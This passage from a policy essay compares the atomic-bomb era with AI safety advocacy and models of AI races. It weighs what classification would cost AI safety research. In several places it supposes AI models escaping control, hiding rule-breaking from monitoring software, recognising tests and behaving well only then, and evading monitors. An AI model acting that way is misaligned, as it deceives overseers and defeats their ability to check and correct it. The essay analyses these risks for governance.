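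The charges covered Oppenheimer's left-wing associations before the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Historians differ over how much each mattered and how large a part Strauss's personal dislike of him played. His opposition to the bomb cannot be the whole explanation, because Conant had opposed it more fiercely and faced no charges. But it made Oppenheimer much easier to attack, given his past associations. His secretary had predicted trouble when she read the 1949 report. The government voided the decision against him in 2022, 55 years after his death.

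### The test ban and other partial successes

Scientists regained some influence after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members had security clearances and direct access to him. They gave him a second opinion on claims from the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, including the claim that nobody could police a ban on nuclear tests.

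The same year, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear dangers. The Pugwash conferences let American and Soviet experts learn what the other side might accept, but the experts attended as individuals and could not commit their governments to it.

In 1958 Eastern and Western experts met officially in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear tests. Five years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

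It is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. They had shown which tests outsiders could detect, and the treaty banned those. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and parents were alarmed by radioactive fallout in milk. In this case fear supported restraint, because fallout came from each government's own tests as well as its rival's. Building more bombs offered no protection from it, and the obvious remedy was to stop testing in the open air.

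The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after it than before, nearly all of them underground. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how public concern gave way to apathy between 1963 and 1980. President Nixon abolished the advisory committee in 1973, after some of its members publicly opposed projects he favored.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

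The Federation of American Scientists now works on AI. Its *Converging Risks* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute funded, presents loss of control to national security readers. It uses their standard formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and acknowledges that an AI system could itself become the threat if its overseers fail. More than 300 people took part in the project's workshops.

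The atomic precedent is a good guide to AI advocacy in several respects:

- Experts who helped to create the technology disagree about it in public, so officials can usually find a distinguished one who supports what they already want.
- The government can withdraw an insider's access. Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and Anthropic lost its federal contracts when it insisted on limits, although neither dispute was about AI escaping control.
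- Insiders may restrain their own allies. Oppenheimer helped to stop Szilard's petition at Los Alamos, and an AI expert with a Pentagon post may be tempted to tell campaigners to keep quiet.
- Advocates do best with a specific request that the people they are addressing can grant. Congress could pass the McMahon Act, but it could not have created an international authority over uranium.

In 1945 the American government owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets, and the scientists argued over which officials should control them. Galison and Bernstein observe that the hydrogen bomb debate was insulated from large industrial interests. The leading American AI models, by contrast, are owned by private companies. This difference is important because an advocate who wins over the Pentagon still has to get those companies to comply, and many of the experts who might advise officials work for the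 companies.

AI has also had no event comparable to Hiroshima. Hatz reports that several scholars contrast the world's unified response to the bombing with the lack of agreement about AI's risks, but the 1945 poll suggests that the response was less unified than they describe. Most Americans did not want the United Nations to control the bomb, even though everyone could see what it did. A dramatic AI accident might likewise settle whether the danger is real but leave people divided over what to do.

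The lack of an explosion in AI development may matter more for enforcement. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test would be hard to hide. A dangerous training run produces no tremors or fallout that could be detected from another continent, so a similar pledge on AI would need inspectors or some way to track computer chips.

The greatest difference is that an atomic bomb does not act on its own. The physicists came closest to the problem of losing control in 1942, when Teller's first rough equations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations that summer indicated that it would not. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether a new system will stay under control.

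This difference ought to make fear of losing control harder to turn into support for an arms race. An official who gave up on international control in 1947 could still reason that more bombs would deter the Soviet Union, but building a second AI system that might escape does not deter the first. Loss of control is more like fallout than a Soviet attack, because a country's own program can cause it. But this comparison helps advocates only with officials who believe that an American system could escape. An official who expects only Chinese systems to escape would see a rival to beat, as officials did in 1949.

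## Whether the national security message feeds an arms race

Critics of national security framing fear that it will lead officials to treat AI the way their predecessors treated the hydrogen bomb, as something a rival must not get first. In their account, officials who hear that AI can decide the balance of power conclude that their country must have the most powerful systems first. A rival government notices and speeds up its own work, and both then spend less time on safety. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, calls this a feedback loop, because each side's acceleration seems to justify the other's.

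Werner was criticizing AI companies that warn about China, and advocates on loss of control can fairly say they are warning about something else. But they can't easily explain why an escaped AI system would be dangerous without saying how powerful it could be. That claim starts the loop, and it may be the only part an official remembers.

### The security dilemma

The loop can occur even if neither government wants conquest. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes two conditions that make the dilemma milder. One is that defense has the advantage over attack, which makes a rival's new weapons less frightening. The other is that defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, so a state can protect itself without seeming to plan an attack.

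Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo described what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Jervis notes that leaving this out strongly biased the analysis. A briefing on AI that compares an American lead only with a Chinese one has the same omission.

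AI does badly on the second condition, because a data center looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to design medicines or plan cyberattacks. The first condition is harder to judge. Coming second would be intolerable if superintelligence could disarm a rival all at once, but if James Fearon is right to doubt this, each country could tolerate the other's lead. An advocate who talks about a decisive "wonder weapon" encourages officials to assume the worse case.

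Some measures that advocates request avoid the dilemma. Resident inspectors in American laboratories, for example, would not threaten China. Research on controlling AI is more ambiguous, because a government that can control a very powerful system can also use it as a weapon.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of the third step. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

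A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and *µ* is 1, a team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to that team. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely. The team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as *s* × *e* is greater than one half.

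At an enmity of 0.5, a team gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams stay completely safe. At an enmity of 1, both cut their safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The race leaves both worse off, because each would have the same chance of winning if both took full precautions.

| Enmity | Safety level each team chooses if neither knows any capabilities | Chance of disaster in that case | Chance of disaster if both know both capabilities |
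|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |

The last column averages over all possible gaps between the teams. When both teams know the gap, the stronger one chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and hardly any when its rival is just behind.

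These results depend on the assumption that cutting corners adds a useful amount of speed. If *µ* were 2, skill would matter so much more than haste that even two bitter enemies with no information would choose complete safety. The model also assumes that the side with the higher score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that second assumption and let luck affect the outcome. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. They also find that when a small lead is less likely to bring victory, a race can be safer if states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, partly because a state that learns it is far behind may give up.

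Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk. They cited excitement over language models, which has proved better founded than they thought. The warning still applies to advocates, because an official who hears that a lead of a few months will be decisive has more reason to cut corners to gain that lead.

### When safety research speeds up deployment

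Advocates who win money for safety research might not offset the pressure to race, because such research can sometimes increase the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows this with a model in which two states learn more about a technology over time. Each decides when to use it, and whether to use a more powerful version or a safer one. A safety improvement makes any given version less dangerous, but it also tempts states to use versions they would previously have considered too risky. In some cases, the second effect is larger.

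This effect, called risk compensation, occurs only if states have been using less powerful AI than they could build. If they already use the most powerful version they can, they can't respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, so the improvement lowers the overall risk. States are more likely to be in this position when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk then.

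Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Dafoe and three colleagues. In this model, competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but a net increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. This gives advocates a reason to ask for limits on deployment as well as money for research. Otherwise, the military may treat better control mainly as permission to use more AI agents, which is roughly how the America First Policy Institute already presents it.

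Stafford and colleagues also find that a state slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. A state far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can win without cutting corners on safety. But if enmity is high, a capable state that is still behind may decide that cutting corners is its only chance of winning. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a secure American lead to gain time for safety, because a lead too small to discourage China might make China more reckless.

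### What fear of losing control does to the payoffs

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. A warning about loss of control can therefore lower enmity without making anyone like the rival more. Suppose officials value their own victory at 100 and both a Chinese victory and an AI disaster at 0, so enmity is 1. If an advocate convinces them that a disaster would be far worse, say −100, a Chinese victory falls halfway between the best and worst outcomes, and enmity drops to 0.5.

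If both governments change their minds in this way, the chance of disaster in the two-team example falls from 50% to zero. If the teams know each other's capabilities, it falls only from 67% to 42%. A message that makes a Chinese victory seem worse raises the chance of disaster, and a briefing on AI as a "national security threat" can easily have both effects.

American advocates can usually brief only one side. The paper gives both teams the same enmity, but its reasoning also applies if one team's enmity falls to 0.5 while the other's stays at 1. If neither team knows its own or the other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is then about 28%. A defense official would quickly object that the more careful team wins only about 40% of the time.

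Two recent models differ on whether fear of catastrophe could stop a race entirely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause or race to superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the benefits of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. When the harm is somewhat smaller, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. When it is smaller still, two closely matched states both race.

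Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a race already under way. Tan argues that a catastrophe would hurt winner and loser equally, so each state faces the same harm whether it deploys first or waits, and the harm does not affect its choice. Both states therefore deploy, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because they would not reduce what the winner gains.

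The models differ mainly in whether one state's restraint reduces the danger. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, so a state that waits faces the same catastrophe with no chance of winning. That is probably too bleak, because a second reckless project adds its own risk. If two projects each had an independent 10% chance of an escape, stopping one would reduce the total risk from 19% to 10%. Still, Tan gives advocates a good reason to warn officials before a race is fully under way.

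Fear of extinction could also make racing seem more acceptable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If the chance of an AI disaster seems low, a state may be more willing to race because it would survive losing.

It is uncertain whether officials' fear is anywhere near strong enough. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and public opinion polls, not from the people who would decide. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited. Rendall and colleagues, like Hendrycks and colleagues, think officials might accept a double-digit risk rather than fall behind a rival.

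### The missile gap

Governments react to the threats they perceive, and in the late 1950s the United States badly misjudged one. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages."

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, in late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 of these missiles by 1960, and the Air Force expected 500. By the end of 1960, the Soviet Union had deployed two. Day's *Of myths and missiles* recounts that definitive proof that these estimates were too high came only in late 1961, from a satellite mission.

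Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four in 1961, yet had built more than 1,000 by 1965. One reason, according to Gresham in an article for Warfare History Network, is that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted the new American force to match the Soviet one in size but relied on inflated estimates from Strategic Air Command, which would operate the missiles.

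Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later gave a different explanation for the American missile buildup. In a 1967 speech described by the website Weapons and Warfare, he said that the Soviet Union had few missiles when he took office but could build many more. The United States was unsure of Soviet intentions, so it built missiles to be safe. This is the security dilemma, and it means that correcting a false estimate may not end a buildup.

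The missile gap is good evidence for the first step of the mechanism and weaker evidence for the others. Khrushchev made his boast before the buildup, so the Soviet Union helped cause the scare. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the American strategy risky, but they don't show that missile builders neglected safety. Stafford and colleagues give a better example of such neglect. President Eisenhower allowed commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded, even though he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

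The claims behind the missile gap were also all about a rival's strength. The closest equivalent to a warning about AI loss of control would have been a warning that American missiles might launch by accident, and the obvious response would have been to improve the locks on the missiles rather than build more of them.

### Security as an argument against regulation

Companies can use national security language to oppose the rules that advocates want. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives examples from March 2025, when companies sent the Trump administration suggestions for its AI plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would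 lose the race to China without the ban, which did not become law.

Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down a lot, and a lead gained this way makes the country safer. Abiri disputes all three claims. The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

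Abiri's examples show how companies use the security argument, but not how much that argument changed policy. Companies that dislike regulation would oppose it anyway, and could cite jobs or innovation.

The Future of Life Institute's request for off-switches concerned the same plan, so officials could hear national security used as an argument both for regulating companies and for leaving them alone. Once both sides appeal to national security, the debate becomes about whether an off-switch or a head start would protect the country better.

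### How China has responded

China's government has publicly rejected American security language. In January 2025, its commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to justify a new rule on exporting AI chips. That July, days after the Trump administration published an AI plan about winning the race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. Such statements are easy to make, and they serve China's wish to look like the more responsible power.

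Spending is better evidence of an arms race than speeches are. Werner notes that in May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. It also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. But Werner presents both moves as responses to American trade restrictions, and the fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so they are weak evidence that Beijing reacts to what Americans say.

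Some in the United States already cite Chinese plans as a reason to race. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited this as a reason for the United States not to pause alone. However, Alibaba's plan does not show that the Chinese government has decided to pursue superintelligence.

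### Whether the race came before the message

Supporters of national security framing can reply that the race started without them. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world." In 2022 the United States subsidized domestic chip factories and tightened limits on selling chips to China, two years before Aschenbrenner's essay and the main appeals to defense officials. Hatz notes that scholars tend not to call the competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. Companies and governments would compete over it for economic reasons even if military leaders had never heard of superintelligence.

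The reply is correct about how the race began, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on advocates having started it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race exists as soon as there are two teams. A message can still change the enmity between them, which determines how much safety each team gives up. The public seems less easily swayed than critics fear. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, an article urging Americans to stay ahead of China did not raise support for military AI, though officials may react differently.

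Researchers could compare how Beijing reacts to American words and to American actions. If its spending and its orders to companies change after new chip restrictions and new American models, but not after speeches, the speeches are probably not driving the race. If they also change after speeches that came with no new restrictions, and Chinese planning documents cite those speeches as a reason, the critics are right that the message feeds the race. Researchers would need to measure separately, in both countries, whether developers spend less time testing models before using them.

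American officials often announce restrictions and make speeches about China at the same time, which makes the comparison difficult. Researchers would also have to separate warnings about China from warnings about loss of control, because only the second kind would test the advocates' message. The White House accord of September 2026 might have been a good test, since it asked American companies to control their own models. But within days Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI safety, so any Chinese reaction could be a response to that instead.

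## What secrecy and classification would cost AI safety

A government that believes it is in an AI race has a reason to hide what it learns, including how to keep AI under control. If advocates persuade defense officials that loss of control threatens the nation, they also hand the subject to agencies that routinely keep secrets. How much secrecy would harm AI safety depends partly on which kind officials choose, because American law has two main kinds and one is much stricter.

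### Ordinary secrets and nuclear secrets

Classification legally restricts information to people who have a government clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Getting a clearance requires passing a background check. Under a 2009 executive order, an authorized official classifies information after deciding that its release could harm national security. Information is "confidential" if its release could cause damage, "secret" if it could cause serious damage, and "top secret" if it could cause exceptionally grave damage.

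The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it, so it usually can't classify a company's discovery about its own model. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. They also may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Framing AI loss of control as a national security threat would weaken the protection for basic research, because the framing is meant to establish that connection.

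Congress wrote the stricter rule into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It applies to "restricted data," which covers information about making or using atomic weapons and producing the material that goes into them. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has seen it, and it stays secret until officials decide that publication is safe. The rule applies even when a private citizen works the information out from library books.

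It is unclear whether courts would enforce the rule against such a citizen. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work, which he had pieced together without a security clearance. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question. A restricted-data law for AI, which Congress has not passed, would face the same legal challenge.

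### What would happen to a safety finding

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company discovers that a common training method causes models to hide rule-breaking from the software that monitors them. The engineer also finds an inexpensive test for the problem. Every developer who uses the method, in any country, would benefit from knowing.

| What the engineer wants to do | If the government has classified the finding | If AI had a restricted-data rule |
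|---|---|---|
| Discuss it with colleagues | Only with those who have a clearance and a need to know | The same, even before any official has seen the finding |
| Ask outsiders to repeat the test | Only cleared people in approved facilities | The same, and the rule would also bind outsiders who found the problem themselves |
| Publish it | After officials declassify it or remove the sensitive parts | After officials rule that this kind of information is safe to release |
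| Tell the British institute, AISI | With approval to disclose it to a foreign government | Only under an agreement that the law specifically allows |
| Warn the public | Officials decide | Officials decide |

Classifying AI safety work might exclude some of the researchers doing it, because the US government normally gives clearances only to citizens and American AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Allies could lose access too. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Congress did not substantially restore the exchange until 1958.

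Classifying a finding limits who can review it, so a mistake is more likely to survive. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of spotting the mistake, 100 reviewers have a 99.4% chance of catching it, while ten have a 40% chance. But cleared reviewers may see the model's weights and training records, which outsiders can't. If that access raises each reviewer's chance to 20%, ten of them have an 89% chance. A small group with good access can therefore do nearly as well as a large one without it, provided that its members think independently, which people who share an employer and a budget often don't.

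### Nuclear accidents and the Drell panel

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive, which a fire or a crash can set off. From 1968, American designers had to show that if the explosive went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT was no more than one in a million.

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of a nuclear weapon's non-nuclear parts, concluded that a fire could defeat the electrical safety devices in older bombs. In 1974 the laboratory urged the government to refit or retire those bombs. Safer designs entered service from 1977, but the armed services were reluctant to pay to replace weapons that worked. By 1990 only about half the arsenal had the modern electrical protection, and about a quarter had an explosive that resists fire and impact.

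People without clearances knew very little of this. In September 1980, a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that a change in the wind could have caused a disaster worse than Chernobyl. Another Sandia engineer wrote in 1969 that a single switch had prevented a hydrogen bomb from exploding over North Carolina in 1961, but the public could not read that document until 2013.

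The secrecy began to break down in May 1990, when the *Washington Post* revealed that the government was quietly repairing nuclear artillery shells. New computer calculations had shown that an impact in the wrong place might cause a nuclear explosion. The directors of the weapons laboratories also told Congress about their concerns about a missile that bombers carried on alert, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off those bombers in June. The House Armed Services Committee then gave three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, access to the secret data. In a public report that December, they wrote that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion from some warheads was greater than people had believed.

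Secrecy was only one cause of the delay. Senior officials had heard the warnings and decided to spend the money on other things. But because of secrecy, an engineer who lost the argument inside the government had nobody else to persuade. Publicity did not fix everything, since the Navy kept the older explosive in its newest submarine warhead despite the panel's concerns. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents that happened between 1950 and 1980. None produced a nuclear explosion, although some scattered plutonium.

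The panel's members were insiders. Foster had run Livermore, and Drell had advised the government for decades. The panel succeeded because it answered to Congress rather than to the services that would have to pay, and because it could publish its findings.

### Cryptography stays mostly open

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that lets strangers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Before then, the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had little academic competition.

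In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing cryptography research might violate the laws on exporting weapons. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. That October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers at a conference because the university's lawyer thought the students would be more vulnerable if the government prosecuted. At MIT, the inventors of a new encryption system stopped mailing out their paper for several months. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors under patent law, then backed down after the orders became public.

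Justice Department lawyers had advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their ideas would violate the First Amendment. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, opened talks with universities, and in 1981 a study group recommended voluntary review. Researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. Export controls on encryption software lasted much longer, but academics could publish.

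The NSA failed to close cryptography to outside researchers mainly because it did not control what they needed. They could work with pencil, paper and an ordinary computer. Banks and technology companies wanted their results, and no law automatically classified new codes. By contrast, the government owned the nuclear weapons, the laboratories and the accident records, so outsiders had almost nothing to examine.

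Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before the Americans did, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. By then the published versions were already protecting commerce on the internet.

AI safety falls between the two cases. Private companies own the leading models, and researchers in many countries publish on how to control them, much as in cryptography. But outsiders need access to a frontier model to study it, so a few companies and agencies can block research by refusing access. Open-weight models are a partial substitute. They let outsiders study many dangerous behaviors, but they trail closed models by some months, so the developers of closed models have usually encountered those behaviors first.

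### What the American government keeps secret now

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

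The order does not mention loss of control, but the classified results would be valuable to anyone estimating the chance that a model breaks out of its developer's computers, since that would take hacking skills. AISI published results showing a steep rise in success on its self-replication tests. If American officials see a similar jump in the classified scores, outside researchers may not hear of it.

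In NSPM-11, signed three days later, the Trump White House ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" by September 3, 2026. It also called for standard methods for testing AI by October 3, written "at appropriate classification levels" and published only "where appropriate". Readers of the public text cannot tell whether the annex will strengthen the memorandum's requirement that AI systems be controllable or allow exceptions to it.

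NSPM-11's wording on tests would allow agencies to publish the general method and classify only the parts that involve weapons or intelligence. However, the memorandum does not direct them to prefer publication or to share their research on controllability with civilian developers, who would need it most.

Some classified testing may have started before either document. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published May 5, 2026, announced agreements that support testing in classified environments. By then CAISI, a center in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the center versions with safeguards weakened or removed, which they would be unlikely to release publicly.

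Much of what the government is hiding may not be classified. In June, Gizmodo relayed a report that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order. By November, that pause had lasted five months. ABC News wrote that month that the center had stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstated the change, since the center had issued guidance on control incidents in October.

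Members of both parties have objected. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reported ban and argued that more published research would help the people who build models and the tests for them. In *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked why the center had also removed documents about its testing agreements, and complained that it would not publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content. Protecting American companies' secrets is a poor reason to withhold those findings.

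The rules of the voluntary program are secret too. The White House still had not released them in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite its agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That may be the most important unanswered question for loss of control, because AISI is one of the few other bodies able to check a frontier model before release.

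### Company secrets

AI companies were hiding safety information long before the NSA became involved, and they would still keep many secrets without classification. They keep training methods from rivals, and OpenAI reportedly knew of one incident for months before disclosing it.

Commercial secrecy is easier to overcome than state secrecy. A company can sue an employee who breaks a contract, but it can't imprison them, and it has no power over a rival's researcher who discovers the same flaw and publishes it. A legislature can also order companies to report. But leaking a state secret can be a crime, and a restricted-data rule would also apply to the rival's researcher.

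Government and corporate secrecy can reinforce each other. A company embarrassed by a test result may be glad if officials classify it, and officials can cite the company's trade secrets when they refuse to release a document. But a government that keeps secrets well can learn more from companies. Developers probably would not have shared models that lacked safeguards with the Commerce Department's center if they had expected the details to leak.

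The disclosures of summer 2026 gave developers elsewhere a reason to check their own test environments for the same faults. If the government had classified the first incident, a few officials might have acted faster, but most developers would not have known what to look for.

### What should stay secret

Some information about AI, including model weights, should stay secret for safety reasons. Instructions for making a biological weapon are still dangerous when they appear in a test's answer key. A report on a new way to get around a model's safeguards can also help attackers until the developer fixes the problem.

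Loss of control is a reason to keep some safety tests secret even if no one is spying. Test questions that appear on the internet can end up in the data that developers use to train later models. A model might then recognize the test and behave well only during it. Testers should hold some questions back, as examiners do, but they can do this without classifying them.

Experts working in secret are sometimes right when outsiders are wrong. In the 1970s the NSA helped shape an American encryption standard, and critics suspected it of planting a weakness. Around 1990 two academics published a powerful new attack and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. Its designers had known about the attack since 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. But outsiders were right about the standard's keys, which Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 were too short. In 1998 a machine that cost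 less than $250,000 found one in 56 hours.

The case for secrecy is strongest for findings that help people misuse AI and weakest for findings about why models escape control. A terrorist gains little from learning that a training method produces deceptive models, while every developer who uses the method needs to know. Even a rival's developers should know, because a Chinese system that escaped could also attack American computers. The Kennedy administration applied similar reasoning to the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In 1962 the Pentagon official John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt it, but kept the engineering details secret.

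Some control research is harder to sort as safe or unsafe to publish. A paper on how a model evaded its monitor helps developers build a better monitor, but a hostile programmer could use it to design an agent that is harder to catch.

### Proposed compromises

One compromise is to publish safety methods and classify the details of dangerous abilities. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls on encryption. The government published the key lengths that triggered those controls but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the tests could stay secret, but De Mooy would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that a developer could predict before training ends whether a model will need one.

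Encryption was an easier case because anyone can check a key's length, while no single number measures a model's ability to hack or deceive. De Mooy suggests using the computing power used in training as a first screen, but warns that developers can improve a model afterward without exceeding that threshold. The joint guidance on control incidents shows that the NSA can publish advice on safety methods when it wants to.

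Another option is to give outside reviewers security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that research centers with long-term government contracts, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the standard. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the Pentagon, which makes them less independent than the Drell panel was.

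Cleared reviewers also need to choose their own questions. In 1993 the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine the secret code in the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities listen with a warrant. They found no significant weakness in it, and they were probably right. But the next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat a different part of the system, the part that let the authorities listen.

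Mandatory incident reports with public summaries would address secrecy by companies as well as by governments. Reports to a government agency, as Ortega proposes, would not by themselves warn other developers, so the agency could also publish a short account of what the AI system did and which safeguard failed, leaving out the model's weights and any unfixed software flaws. American nuclear regulators already publish reports of events at power plants but withhold details that would help an attacker.

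De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and give prompt notice whenever it restricts a model. If officials failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would be told, and repeated failures would end the program unless legislators renewed it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, proposes letting companies challenge restrictions in court. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, but they often defer to officials on national security.

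These proposals would not be enough if safety findings could stay secret indefinitely. A law could require officials to publish any finding about loss of control within, say, 90 days, unless a named official explained to Congress in writing why a particular part had to stay secret. This would reverse the 1946 rule, under which information stays secret until somebody decides to release it.
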